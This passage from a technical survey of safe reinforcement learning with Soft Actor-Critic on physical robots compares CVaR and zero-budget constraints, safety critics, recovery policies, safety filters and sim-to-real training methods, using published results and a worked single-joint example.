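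Tetteh and Fleming compared three main methods, including SAC-Lagrangian, and none brought the tail of the cost distribution within budget on any of four navigation tasks. On a related task, they tried four families of stronger constraints, some based on CVaR, but the return collapsed before the tail became acceptable. The tail was much easier to control on the velocity tasks, where even an ordinary Lagrangian method could succeed with a lower internal budget, at least in single-seed tests. They link the difference to how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding, since a tail constraint cannot help much if such episodes hardly exist.

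### Safe Langevin SAC

Worst-Case SAC (WCSAC) added CVaR to SAC by having the critic predict a distribution of future costs. *GIN* (2022) describes the original version as approximating that distribution with a Gaussian and tuning the safety weight alongside the entropy weight.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, changed three parts of this design. Their method, SL-SAC, trains several pairs of reward critics and adds random noise to each weight update, a technique called Langevin dynamics. The noise keeps the critics different from one another and helps them escape poor solutions. A single cost critic learns the quantiles of future cost without assuming a Gaussian, and the actor pays λ times the average of the upper quantiles. The value of λ follows the CVaR of recent episodes' actual costs:

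λ ← max( 0, λ + η( CVaR_ε[recent episode costs] − ξ ) )

WCSAC bases its penalty on the critic's risk estimate, so the penalty stays too low if the critic underestimates risk early in training. SL-SAC doesn't depend on this estimate, but it can adjust λ for high-cost episodes only after they occur.

Keswani and colleagues also compared the guarantees of average-cost and CVaR constraints. With a perfect critic, limiting the average cost to 25 still allows a CVaR of up to 250 at ε = 0.1, whereas limiting the CVaR to 25 keeps it there or lower. If the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, its CVaR estimate can be off by up to δ/√ε, or about 3.2δ.

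They tested SL-SAC on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25, five seeds and 30 evaluation episodes per seed. It had the lowest average cost on seven, including a tie at zero with WCSAC. On velocity tasks, they report cuts of 19 to 63 per cent against the best competing methods. The table shows four of those tasks and one navigation task:

| Task | SL-SAC cost | Lowest cost of any other method | SL-SAC return | Best return of another method within budget |
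|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3,104 | 2,846 |
| Walker velocity | 5.1 | 13.9 | 3,004 | 2,873 |
| Swimmer velocity | 2.4 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 21.2 |
| Hopper velocity | 12.5 | 15.4 | 1,293 | 1,040 |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 16.9 | 3.2 | 11.0 | 16.4 |

The improvement on Walker is substantial, but the 19 per cent cut on Hopper is well within the noise, since the reported spread for SL-SAC was 23.4. Results for the baseline, SAC-Lagrangian, also vary between studies. Its average cost on the HalfCheetah velocity task was 7 in Keswani and colleagues' tests and 308 in Tetteh and Fleming's, so a lead over it depends heavily on how it was set up.

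The benchmark table gives average costs, as Tetteh and Fleming point out, so it does not show that the tail of the cost distribution was within budget. In a driving simulator with a budget of 0.1 per episode, SL-SAC settled at a lower cost than the other methods, but every method stayed above the limit.

### Budgets of zero

A collision that breaks a gearbox calls for a budget of zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, gave eleven methods that target on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training each for 20 million steps with five seeds. The two Lagrangian methods below are on-policy relatives of SAC-Lagrangian with the same kind of multiplier. The table gives the share of episodes at the end of training without a single violation:

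| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circling | 86% | 81% | 99% |
| Point robot, pushing | 59% | 78% | 79% |
| Car, pushing | 65% | 89% | 71% |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 47% | 79% | 68% |
| Car, reaching goals | 45% | 75% | 66% |
| Hopper velocity | 58% | 60% | 100% |
| Swimmer velocity | 57% | 33% | 98% |

PPO-Lagrangian broke a supposedly hard limit in 14 to 55 per cent of episodes, and TRPO-Lagrangian in 11 to 67 per cent. Where TRPO-Lagrangian looked safer than SB-TRPO, it hardly did the task. Its return for reaching goals with the point robot was 0.11, compared with 2.4 for SB-TRPO.

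Wagner and colleagues explain that with a cost limit of zero, the multiplier λ can never decrease, because an episode's cost cannot be negative. A low starting value permits violations, while a high one can leave the policy permanently too cautious. Their method, SB-TRPO, does not use a multiplier. It allows only a small policy change in each update, and the update must achieve a set share of the largest cost reduction possible within that change (75 per cent in these tests). The update can use any remaining freedom to improve reward.

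With SB-TRPO, 99 per cent of episodes are free of violations, but that would still be poor protection for a machine that one collision can break. At that rate, if episodes are independent, the chance of 400 in a row without a violation is about 2 per cent. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation or another setting that contains the damage.

### A tilt limit on the Minitaur

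Constrained SAC was used on physical robots early. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which describes the Minitaur's first training with SAC, named manual resets and the lack of a safety layer as major remaining problems. Ha, Xu and colleagues addressed both on the same type of robot in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020).

They constrained the tilt of the robot's body, to 15° of pitch and 30° of roll. The safety signal was whichever margin was smaller:

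f = min( 15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll| )

A second critic predicted future values of f, and SAC tuned one multiplier for entropy and another for safety. Because f changed in proportion to the robot's tilt, it signalled danger before a fall. However, training a single safety multiplier on averages lets safe steps offset unsafe ones. For example, nine steps at 5° of pitch and one at 90° are on average 1.5° within the limit.

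A scheduler kept the robot inside its training area by switching between separate policies for walking forwards and backwards. On flat ground, the robot learned both in about an hour and a half. Two of the three runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two after the robot got stuck in a corner. The 2018 run had needed hundreds. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on doormats, and a person had to step in 20 to 30 times, largely because the areas were smaller.

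These resets do not measure falls, because a hand-written routine stood the robot up again. The fall counts come from simulation, with five seeds. The constrained version fell about 40 times while learning, and SAC without a safety term fell more than 100 times. A well-chosen fixed penalty reduced falls further, but the multiplier avoided the repeated trials on the robot needed to find that penalty.

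### Safety critics and recovery policies

A cost critic becomes a *safety critic* when the only cost is 1 for failure and the episode ends there. Without discounting, it estimates the probability of ever failing after a given command:

Q_safe(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_safe E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ], where c is 1 if the machine has failed

The discount γ_safe strongly affects how risky a distant collision appears. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of this kind called SQRL, which used a discount of 0.7 according to *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021). With that discount, a collision that is certain to happen ten commands later on the example joint would appear as a risk of only 3 per cent. A threshold of 5 per cent, one of the values SQRL used in a navigation task, would miss it.

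SQRL adds the critic's risk estimate to SAC's objective as a penalty, with a multiplier separate from the temperature, and rejects commands whose estimated risk is too high. In simulation, a Minitaur that had practised walking at 0.3 m/s then learned to reach 0.4 m/s. It fell in about 5 per cent of attempts, roughly a third of the rate for ordinary SAC.

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used separate policies for reward and safety. A SAC policy is trained on the task reward alone. When the safety critic's risk estimate for its command exceeds a threshold, a *recovery policy*, trained to minimise predicted risk, acts instead. Neither policy has to balance reward against risk, but the machine's safety now depends on the critic detecting danger while it can still be avoided.

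They tested the method on a surgical robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. Over three runs per method, its ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method tested, even though the Lagrangian version of SAC started with the same pre-trained critic. In most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. The critic had detected the risk, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was not good enough to prevent the violation.

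*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) also used a recovery policy on a real robot. The robot did not fall in 45 minutes of learning an efficient gait or 29 minutes of learning to walk with its feet close together. It fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs.

### Learning about failure without failing

With all these methods, every stored transition has a cost of zero until the joint first hits its stop. Until then, a cost critic that predicts zero everywhere fits the data perfectly, and raising λ has no effect because it multiplies zero. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) state in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that zero failures is impossible with only a failure signal and no earlier data.

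One answer is to collect the failures where they do less damage. SQRL trains its critic first in a simulator or another setting where falls are acceptable. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected failures by steering their robots towards obstacles under controlled conditions, and their method performed much worse without this data. In one simulated task, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough.

The data must cover the states and commands that matter later. Gentle contacts at 1 rad/s would provide little information about braking the example joint from 4 rad/s. SQRL's safety proof assumes such coverage and an exact critic. It also assumes that every non-failure state has a command leading to another safe state, which is false for a joint moving too fast to brake before it hits its stop.

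Another answer is to assign a cost to dangerous states before any damage occurs, as Ha and colleagues did with tilt. For the joint, a good rule is to apply the cost whenever half torque could no longer stop it in time, that is, when v²/20 exceeds 1 − q. At 4 rad/s this warning zone begins at 0.2 rad, about five commands before the last safe braking point at 0.6 rad. A fixed warning angle would work less well, since at the same speed a warning at 0.9 rad would come long after braking should have begun. The critic can learn from runs that enter the warning zone and still stop, although early in training nothing ensures that the joint will stop.

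Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead made the critic pessimistic. They added a term to its loss that raises the predicted risk of commands the policy prefers and lowers it for commands already in the buffer:

w( E[Q_C] over recorded commands − E[Q_C] over the policy's commands )

The weight w sets how cautious the method is. Across five simulated tasks, the method cut failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods. It also has a proven upper bound on the failure probability after each update, but one term in the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this expression equals 10,000, so the bound is useful only if each update changes the policy very little.

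*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* points out that this pessimism holds on average, not for every state and command. It is weakest when the policy's commands closely resemble the recorded ones, because the two terms then nearly cancel. If the joint has never reached 4 rad/s near its stop, the critic may still rate a push there as safe. The stopping-distance formula gives the right answer without any collision data because it follows from the joint's inertia and torque limit.

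## Safety layers that override the learned command

The stopping-distance formula predicts collisions, so a program called a *safety filter* can apply it to every torque that SAC proposes and replace the unsafe ones. Beneath the filter, simpler protections in the motor's electronics and wiring work even if the learning software fails.

### Cut-offs, position stops and emergency stops

The lowest layer is in the motor drive. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so a cap on current also caps torque, whatever the network outputs. A thermal cut-off handles longer overloads, such as the one that stopped the Open Ant's knee motor. Neither uses the joint's angle, so the joint can still hit its end stop under an ordinary torque.

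A watchdog timer brakes the motor when commands stop arriving. Without one, the drive could keep applying the last command after the computer running SAC freezes. If that command is 5 N m, the example joint, starting from rest at 0 rad, hits its stop after 0.45 s at 4.5 rad/s.

A position stop triggers full braking at a fixed angle. With the trigger at 0.95 rad, the joint avoids hitting the mechanical stop only if it reaches that angle at less than about 1.4 rad/s. If it arrives at 4 rad/s, it still hits the mechanical stop at 3.7 rad/s. Moving the trigger to 0.6 rad would protect the joint at 4 rad/s but put the goal at 0.9 rad out of reach.

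An emergency stop that only cuts power can make a collision worse. The example joint has no friction, so if it loses power at 0.5 rad and 4 rad/s, it coasts into the end stop with all 4 J of its energy. Full braking would have stopped it at 0.9 rad. Many industrial machines therefore brake before removing power, or have a mechanical brake that engages when power fails. Human reaction time also matters, because at 4 rad/s the joint turns 1 rad in a quarter of a second.

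### A filter that allows for delay

Preventing the collision requires a calculation that uses both angle and speed. The calculation must also allow for delay, because at 4 rad/s a 20 ms lag moves the last safe braking point from 0.6 to 0.52 rad.

Even sending the braking command at 0.52 rad is too late if the previous command accelerated the joint. With a 10 N m command already on its way to the motor, the joint speeds up to 4.4 rad/s and moves 0.084 rad before braking begins. It then needs 0.484 rad to stop, so the braking command must go out by 0.43 rad.

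A filter for the joint therefore needs the measured angle q and speed v, the torque already in transit u₀ and the proposed torque u. It first predicts the state in which the new command will take effect:

q₁ = q + 0.02v + 0.0004u₀, v₁ = v + 0.04u₀

It then predicts the result of holding u for one command:

q₂ = q₁ + 0.02v₁ + 0.0004u, v₂ = v₁ + 0.04u

If the joint is still moving towards the stop, the filter accepts u when q₂ + v₂²/40 ≤ 1. For example, at 0.47 rad and 4 rad/s with no torque in transit, the joint will be at 0.55 rad when the command takes effect. The filter then accepts only torques from −10 to about −3.7 N m.

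### Projection, barriers and reachability

Filters differ in what they do with a rejected command. A *projection filter* executes the nearest safe one:

executed command = argmin ‖b − a‖², over all safe commands b

Here a is the command SAC proposed. If SAC proposes a push of 5 N m when the limit is −3.7, the joint brakes with 3.7 N m. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such minimal corrections leave few safe commands for the next step. In this example, the joint ends up at the edge of the viable states and needs full braking for about ten commands.

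When no formula gives the safe commands, a *predictive* filter searches for a sequence of commands that ends in a known safe state, such as standing still. If the search covers only five commands, it can bring the joint to a stop only from speeds of 2 rad/s or less. The filter would therefore reject many safe states at higher speeds, which makes it stricter than necessary but not unsafe.

A *control barrier function* h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how quickly h may fall:

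dh/dt ≥ −κh

The constant κ sets how closely the machine may approach the edge at a given speed. For the joint, h can be the distance left over after full braking, 1 − q − v²/40. Working out dh/dt gives an upper limit on torque while the joint moves towards the stop:

a ≤ 10(κh/v − 1)

A *reachability filter* calculates the smallest margin that the machine would ever have if it were controlled as safely as possible from now on:

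V(s) = min( g(s), max over a of V(s′) )

Here g is the current distance to the limit. For the joint moving towards its stop, V is also 1 − q − v²/40. The filter executes the proposed command if it would keep V at or above zero in the next state. Otherwise a fallback controller takes over and, for the joint, applies full braking.

The table shows what each filter executes when SAC proposes 5 N m at 4 rad/s, assuming no delay and κ = 10 per second:

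| Angle | Projection | Barrier function | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 rad | 5 N m | 0 | 5 N m |
| 0.4 rad | 5 N m | −5 N m | 5 N m |
| 0.5 rad | 2.3 N m | −7.5 N m | −10 N m |
| 0.55 rad | −3.7 N m | −8.8 N m | −10 N m |

The barrier filter acts earliest and most gradually. The reachability filter restricts SAC the least, but it can cause rough motion. If SAC keeps proposing 5 N m from 0.5 rad, the reachability filter applies full braking twice and then accepts the proposed torque, so the torque jumps by 15 N m, compared with about 1 N m per command from default exploration noise.

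Each guarantee depends on different information:

| Filter | Information required | When the guarantee fails |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | The safe commands in every state, or a model for finding them | The model is wrong, or the solver finds no answer in time |
| Barrier function | A valid h and equations of motion that are linear in the command | Disturbances exceed the assumed bound, or commands last too long |
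| Reachability | V for every state and a fallback controller | V is only approximate, or the fallback responds too weakly |

The barrier formula assumes continuous control, but the joint receives only 50 commands a second, which is not always enough. When the joint is at rest at 0.995 rad, h is not changing, so the formula permits a full push. After 0.02 s, the joint is at 0.999 rad and moving at 0.4 rad/s, too fast to stop in time.

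All three filters also fail if the machine differs too much from the model. If a load raises the joint's inertia from 0.5 to 0.6 kg m², a filter that starts braking at 0.6 rad and 4 rad/s lets the joint hit the stop at 1.6 rad/s. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that covers every behaviour the real machine can show, and measurements accurate within known bounds.

Reachability calculations also become impractical as the number of state variables grows. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables, while Oh, Nguyen and colleagues put it at six in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). An arm with seven joints has fourteen state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint.

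### Filters learned from data

A neural network can approximate V for larger machines, but its errors weaken the guarantee. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) compensate for these errors by raising the threshold at which the filter takes over. They trained one filter with SAC on a simulated point mass, which has the same equations of motion as the example joint. At a threshold of zero, the learned safe set lay entirely inside the exact one, and raising the threshold shrank it further. In a simulated car task, their tuned filter prevented every violation in the test episodes, but it doesn't guarantee safety when the learned values are wrong.

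*CrossSafe* tests whether one learned filter can protect different robots. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, used SAC to train the fallback controller and a critic that estimates the smallest future distance to an obstacle. The critic's training target is

y = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min( g(s), max over a of Q(s′, a) )

The study used five simulated two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking blocks. A planner that ignored an added obstacle proposed the movements. Each filter was trained on four robots and tested on all five:

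| Condition | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed | Average contact force |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% | 180 N |
| Filter, robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% | 114 N |
| Filter, robot left out of training | 49.8% | 29.4% | 103 N |

The filter worked to some extent on unfamiliar robots, but a collision in half of all episodes is far too many for real hardware. One of the five robots collided more often with a filter trained on the other four (56.0 per cent of episodes) than with no filter (51.6 per cent). The full calculation also takes 73 ms, but the robots need a command every 40 ms. On the example joint moving at 4 rad/s, a 73 ms delay would move the last safe braking point from 0.6 to 0.31 rad.

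### A flat critic and free entropy

Filters also change what SAC learns. At 0.55 rad and 4 rad/s without delay, a projection filter replaces every proposed torque from −3.7 to +10 N m with −3.7 N m. These proposals make up 69 per cent of the torque range, and all lead to the same reward and next state.

A safety filter can map several unsafe proposals to the same safe command, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They proved that an exact critic is flat across these proposals, so it gives the actor no gradient back towards the safe range. They then trained a critic for one state of a simulated quadrotor and updated a policy 50 times. The policy reached the best safe command without a filter, but with one it settled on an unsafe command, which the filter corrected to a safe command that was not the best.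 An imperfect critic may slope in this region, which can reduce the problem.

Their analysis of policy updates excludes SAC, but SAC's critic is still flat, because the proposed command affects the Q-value only through the reward and next state. The entropy bonus adds another problem, because SAC's ideal policy is proportional to exp(Q/α) and so spreads proposals evenly wherever Q is flat. If SAC measures entropy on the proposals, an even spread over this region has an entropy of 0.31, compared with the default target of −1. At α = 0.2, this difference adds 0.26 units of reward per command, even though the motor receives the same torque every time.

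A projection filter can reverse the safety margin seen on the fenced cliff in *Viability of Future Actions*. That margin arose because the fence removed options beside the cliff. With a projection filter, the policy can still propose any action near the limit, so entropy no longer discourages it from approaching and may even draw it closer.

The extra entropy in states where the filter overrides the command also affects temperature tuning. If the joint spends a fifth of its time in these states, its average entropy elsewhere must fall to about −1.33 to meet the target. This reduces the usual torque noise from 0.9 to about 0.64 N m where the filter is inactive, so SAC explores less there.

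One remedy is to rescale the policy's output to the safe range, which Krasowski and colleagues call *action masking*. With limits of −10 and −3.7 N m, a proposal of 5 N m becomes 5.3 N m of braking, and different proposals always give different torques. If SAC then measures the entropy of the rescaled torques, a narrow safe range again lowers the bonus. The method requires the whole safe range, which is hard to calculate when several motors interact. Their version for continuous commands worked well on a pendulum but gave mixed results on a quadrotor.

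### Which command to store

When the filter changes a proposed torque of 5 N m to −3.7 N m, the replay buffer can record either value. If it stores the proposal, the critic learns that 5 N m is safe in that state, which is true only while the filter is running. Storing the proposal also produces the flat region.

Storing the executed torque gives the critic an accurate record of the joint's motion, which off-policy learning can use. But the buffer then contains no unsafe torques, so the critic must extrapolate to them and may overestimate the value of one such as 5 N m. The filter prevents the joint from applying that torque, so new data never corrects the error. The critic's training targets can spread the error to other states unless the algorithm also filters the sampled next command a′.

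Another option is to store the proposal and subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w × (proposed command − executed command)²

This penalty gives the flat region a slope towards the safe range. With w = 1 and α = 0.2, and ignoring other effects, the ideal policy's unsafe proposals follow half a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3.2 N m. Reducing that to 0.9 N m requires raising w to about 12. The penalty should apply to the proposed torque, because applying it to the executed torque would lower the critic's value estimate for the safe command.

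Krasowski and colleagues compared these choices on a simulated quadrotor, using ten seeds for each of five algorithms, including SAC. They tested a projection filter and one that replaced unsafe commands with random safe ones:

| Stored data | Result with projection | Result with random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed command | Much worse than with random replacement | Good |
| Executed command | Better than storing the proposal | Worse than storing the proposal |
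| Proposed command with penalty | Best return, fewest corrections | Best return, fewest corrections |

The comparison favours storing the proposal with a penalty, but it averages results across all five algorithms. Storing the executed command did the most harm in PPO, which needs data from its current policy, so SAC may tolerate it better. The test used a constant penalty, but Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work, including quadrotor hardware experiments, in which penalties proportional to the correction did better than constant penalties or no penalty.

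### Whether filters block useful exploration

A perfect filter blocks every command leading out of the viable states and changes no others. Oh and colleagues proved that the best policy trained and used with such a filter earns the same long-run return as the best policy that never breaks a limit. The common objection that filters stop a policy from finding good behaviour therefore need not hold for a perfect filter.

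In the proof, the filtered policy cannot do better than the best safe policy because every filtered command is safe. The best safe policy is still available because the filter leaves safe commands unchanged. The theorem assumes that training starts in a viable state and that neither the machine nor the filter changes. It applies to ordinary return, so SAC's entropy bonus can still favour a different policy. It does not cover how quickly the policy learns.

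Oh and colleagues then trained SAC on two simulated driving tasks with five seeds. One filter simulated each proposed command followed by an attempt to stop, and it allowed no violations in either task. Another relied on a learned value function and allowed some violations, though fewer than unfiltered SAC. With either filter, SAC's final return matched or exceeded that of unfiltered SAC. On a task that rewarded fast circling near walls, the simulation-based filter also sped up learning because it prevented unproductive crashes.

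Results are worse when a filter is more restrictive than necessary. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that switches abruptly to a fallback controller at the edge of a conservative safe region. In a cart-pole task, the fallback steered the cart to 0 m, while the policy's goal was 0.1 or 0.2 m away. The critic's error rose sharply, and the filter's intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps.

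Their own method, AutoSafe, blends the two commands gradually:

executed command = (1 − λ) × proposed command + λ × fallback command

λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

The margin m is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge, where λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. The policy learns p, which sets how late the fallback takes effect. At m = 0.3, λ is 0.59 for p = 1 but 0.22 for p = 5.

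Blending also multiplies the exploration noise by 1 − λ. If the joint's policy proposes 2 N m with noise of 0.9 N m and the fallback is full braking, λ = 0.5 gives a mean of −4 N m and noise of 0.45 N m. AutoSafe measures entropy on the executed command, so halving the noise lowers entropy by 0.69 nats. This should discourage the policy from staying near the limit, although the study did not test this effect separately.

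The table shows average returns and violations over five seeds, with SAC as the learning algorithm for AutoSafe:

| Method | Cart-pole return | Cart-pole violations | Quadrotor return | Quadrotor violations | Quadruped return | Quadruped violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no filter | 479 | 74 | 0.6 | 2,437 | 602 | 1,896 |
| Abrupt switch | 385 | 0 | 17.5 | 50 | 1,881 | 0.2 |
| Barrier function | 448 | 44 | 132 | 877 | 13 | 17,502 |
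| AutoSafe | 478 | 0 | 741 | 0 | 2,015 | 0 |

The abrupt filter reduced the return on the cart-pole but did better than SAC without a filter on the quadrotor and quadruped. AutoSafe has a clear advantage on the quadrotor, but its lead over the abrupt filter on the quadruped is well within the variation between seeds. The barrier filter's violations show that a nominal guarantee offers little protection when its assumptions do not hold.

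Cao and colleagues also ran AutoSafe on a real cart-pole at 50 commands a second. A small computer on the machine applied the safety rules while a workstation trained the policy. In three runs, the policy improved without breaking a limit and relied less on the fallback controller over time. The method still needs this controller to be reliable, and an engineer must design it from a model of the machine.

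ATACOM instead scales down motion towards a limit. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it in terms of the remaining margin μ. The layer first cancels any existing drift towards the limit, then restricts changes in the margin to

dμ/dt = (exp(βμ) − 1) × u

Here u is the rate the layer requests. The factor in front approaches zero at the limit, and a smaller β slows the machine earlier. The original method also weakened commands that led away from the limit, so a robot could stay near it longer than necessary. The new version weakens only commands that would reduce the margin.

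With SAC and 15 seeds per experiment, this change sped up learning on simulated air hockey and quadrotor tasks. Violations were generally similar or lower, except early in training. SAC without the layer could not learn the hardest task, air hockey with a seven-joint arm. On that task, the new method's faster movements caused small violations because its model left out the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

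### Planning with several possible machines

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses model error by planning with several models. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do not correct individual commands. They choose a policy whose predicted cost stays within budget in every sampled model:

expected cost in model m ≤ budget − safety margin, for every m

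Suppose the sampled models give the example joint an inertia of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.7 kg m². A policy that avoids the stop in all three models must begin full braking by 0.44 rad when the joint is moving at 4 rad/s, because the joint with the largest inertia needs 0.56 rad to come to rest. If the true inertia is 0.8 kg m², the policy can still drive the joint into the stop.

The method also requires each policy to visit states where the models are uncertain, unless it already does so in pursuing reward. As data accumulates, the models agree more closely and the policy can use more of the machine's range. The proof shows that the method stays within budget in every episode with high probability, but it assumes a known bound on model error and a safe starting policy. The proof also applies to a statistical model called a Gaussian process, whereas the hardware version used an ensemble of neural networks.

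Vignola and colleagues tested that version on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to drive around a pile of tyres. They first trained it on recorded drives, and gave the policy the past five measurements to help it handle delays. The safety constraint limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions. Over three seeds, the method improved on the starting policy and stayed within this limit, while a version that used only the ensemble's average prediction lost more energy in collisions.

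The method limits only the expected cost. It does not check each command before the motor receives it, as a filter would, although an engineer could add one.

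## Moving exploration off the machine

A safety layer has to intervene because SAC sends random commands to the motors. Engineers can move much of this random exploration off the machine and into a simulator or a model learned from data. They can also use human examples or a policy that already works to narrow what SAC tries on the machine. The machine can still break a limit under each of these approaches.

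### Why PPO came to dominate parallel simulators

Raffin (2025), in *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, traces the standard recipe for walking robots to 2021, when researchers at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA trained walking policies in minutes on one workstation by simulating thousands of robots at once. They used PPO, whose need for fresh data matters little when a simulator produces tens of thousands of transitions a second. Many later projects built on the published code.

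Raffin also found a more accidental reason for PPO's dominance. The simulator allowed commands from −100 to +100. On the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a command of 100 set a joint's target 1,432° from its default angle. PPO starts with an unsquashed Gaussian whose standard deviation is 1, so it never came near these limits. Even after training, almost all its commands lay between −5 and +5.

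SAC scales its tanh output to the full permitted action range. With the same starting standard deviation, its actions cluster near both limits, so the simulated robots thrashed and learned nothing. Raffin cut the range to 3 per cent of its original width, used a network like PPO's and lowered the starting temperature. The robots then learned to walk, but SAC trained more slowly and less consistently than PPO, and its robots tended to hold one leg in the air.

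Many SAC programs also make one gradient update per time step, however many robots the simulator runs. With 1,000 robots, that is one update per 1,000 transitions. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) found that this badly undertrains SAC. More updates helped, up to a point that depended on the task.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) identified another fault, which lies in how SAC handles time limits. Simulators usually cut an episode off after a fixed time. If SAC treats the cut-off as a fall, the critic learns that the robot can earn no reward after that point. With a discount of 0.97, a robot that earns 1 unit per step should have a value of about 33, but the faulty target would be 1. The remedy is to store the last state before the reset and estimate the value from there.

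With this correction, tighter command ranges and returns calculated over five steps, SAC matched PPO on five simulated four-legged robots and beat it on two humanoids. SAC still needed more computing time than PPO, partly because it made 200 gradient updates for every 20 of PPO's, and its results varied more between seeds.

### FastSAC and FlashSAC

FastSAC first appeared as a side experiment in *FastTD3* (2025), where it learned faster than ordinary SAC but more slowly than the paper's main method. Seo and colleagues then stabilised it, partly by using the robot's joint limits to set the range of each command. The policy's commands are target joint angles, and a simple controller applies a torque roughly proportional to each joint's distance from its target.

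Keeping the targets within the joint limits also affects safety, because the controller stops pushing a joint outwards once it reaches its limit, although a fast joint can still overshoot. If these bounds leave a robot with too little torque, Seo and colleagues recommend removing them. The policy can then set a target beyond the limit to make the controller push harder, but the controller may also push the joint into its stop.

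FastSAC trained a walking policy in 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. During training, the simulator varied friction, mass and delay and pushed the robots at random, a technique called *domain randomisation*. FastSAC policies also ran on real humanoids, and a Unitree G1 completed a dance lasting more than two minutes.

For FlashSAC, Kim and colleagues instead stored up to 10 million transitions and made only two updates per 1,024 new transitions, one from each simulated robot. Each update used a batch of 2,048, so the average transition contributed to about four updates, compared with 256 in default SAC. To learn enough from so few updates, they used networks with 2.5 million parameters, at least five times the usual size.

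Large critics tend to amplify their own errors, so FlashSAC limits the size of the network's weights, internal signals and gradients. It also reuses each random noise sample for several steps, which makes exploration smoother.

A real G1 with 29 joints walked on flat ground after about 20 minutes of simulated training with FlashSAC, compared with about 3 hours with PPO. Climbing 15 cm stairs took about 4 hours of training with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO. Both methods used the same rewards and the same techniques for transfer to the robot.

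SAC is now a practical choice for parallel simulation, but its speed relative to PPO depends heavily on the task and the implementation. FlashSAC did only slightly better than PPO on simulated gripper arms and four-legged robots, and Sabatini and colleagues' version of SAC was slower than PPO. *Speeding Up SAC with Massively Parallel Simulation* reports that a fairly standard SAC matched or beat tuned PPO in computing time on four manipulation tasks.

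The remaining physical risk is simulator error. Suppose a simulator omits the example joint's 20 ms delay, and the policy learns to brake from 4 rad/s at the last possible moment. The real joint then hits its stop at about 1.8 rad/s, even without exploration noise. Varying the delay in simulation would teach the policy to brake earlier, but engineers can only vary the properties they have thought of.

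### LIFT and exploration in a learned model

A learned model can correct some of these errors because engineers fit it to data from the target machine. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, use such a model for all random exploration after the initial training. Their method, LIFT, has three stages:

1. SAC trains a walking policy in a parallel simulator, and the program saves every transition.
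2. A network learns from these transitions to correct a set of physics equations. The equations and the network together form the *world model*.
3. The target machine runs the policy's mean actions and records the results. The program updates the world model, lets SAC explore inside it with random commands, and sends the improved policy back to the machine. This stage repeats until the policy stops improving.

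In the first stage, raising the update-to-data ratio from 1 to 10 helped SAC learn from fewer samples, without the ensembles, dropout or resets that high ratios often require. Higher ratios added little. Huang and colleagues suggest that varied data from 1,024 randomised simulations prevented early overfitting, and they do not claim the result holds elsewhere. They appear to count updates per simultaneous step of all the simulated robots, so a ratio of 10 would mean about one update per 100 transitions. The result is therefore weak evidence for how 10 updates per command would work on a single machine.

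The world model starts from known masses and shapes. For the example joint, it would be

0.5 × acceleration = motor torque + learned correction

If a torque of 10 N m accelerates the real joint at 18 rad/s² instead of 20, the network learns a correction of −1 N m, which could represent friction. On a walking robot, the correction also accounts for contact with the ground. The network also estimates its uncertainty, and the program samples each predicted state using that estimate.

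Each exploratory run inside the model starts from a recorded state and lasts at most 20 commands, or 0.4 s. It ends early if the simulated robot's height, tilt or speed goes out of bounds. SAC then trains on the real and simulated transitions together.

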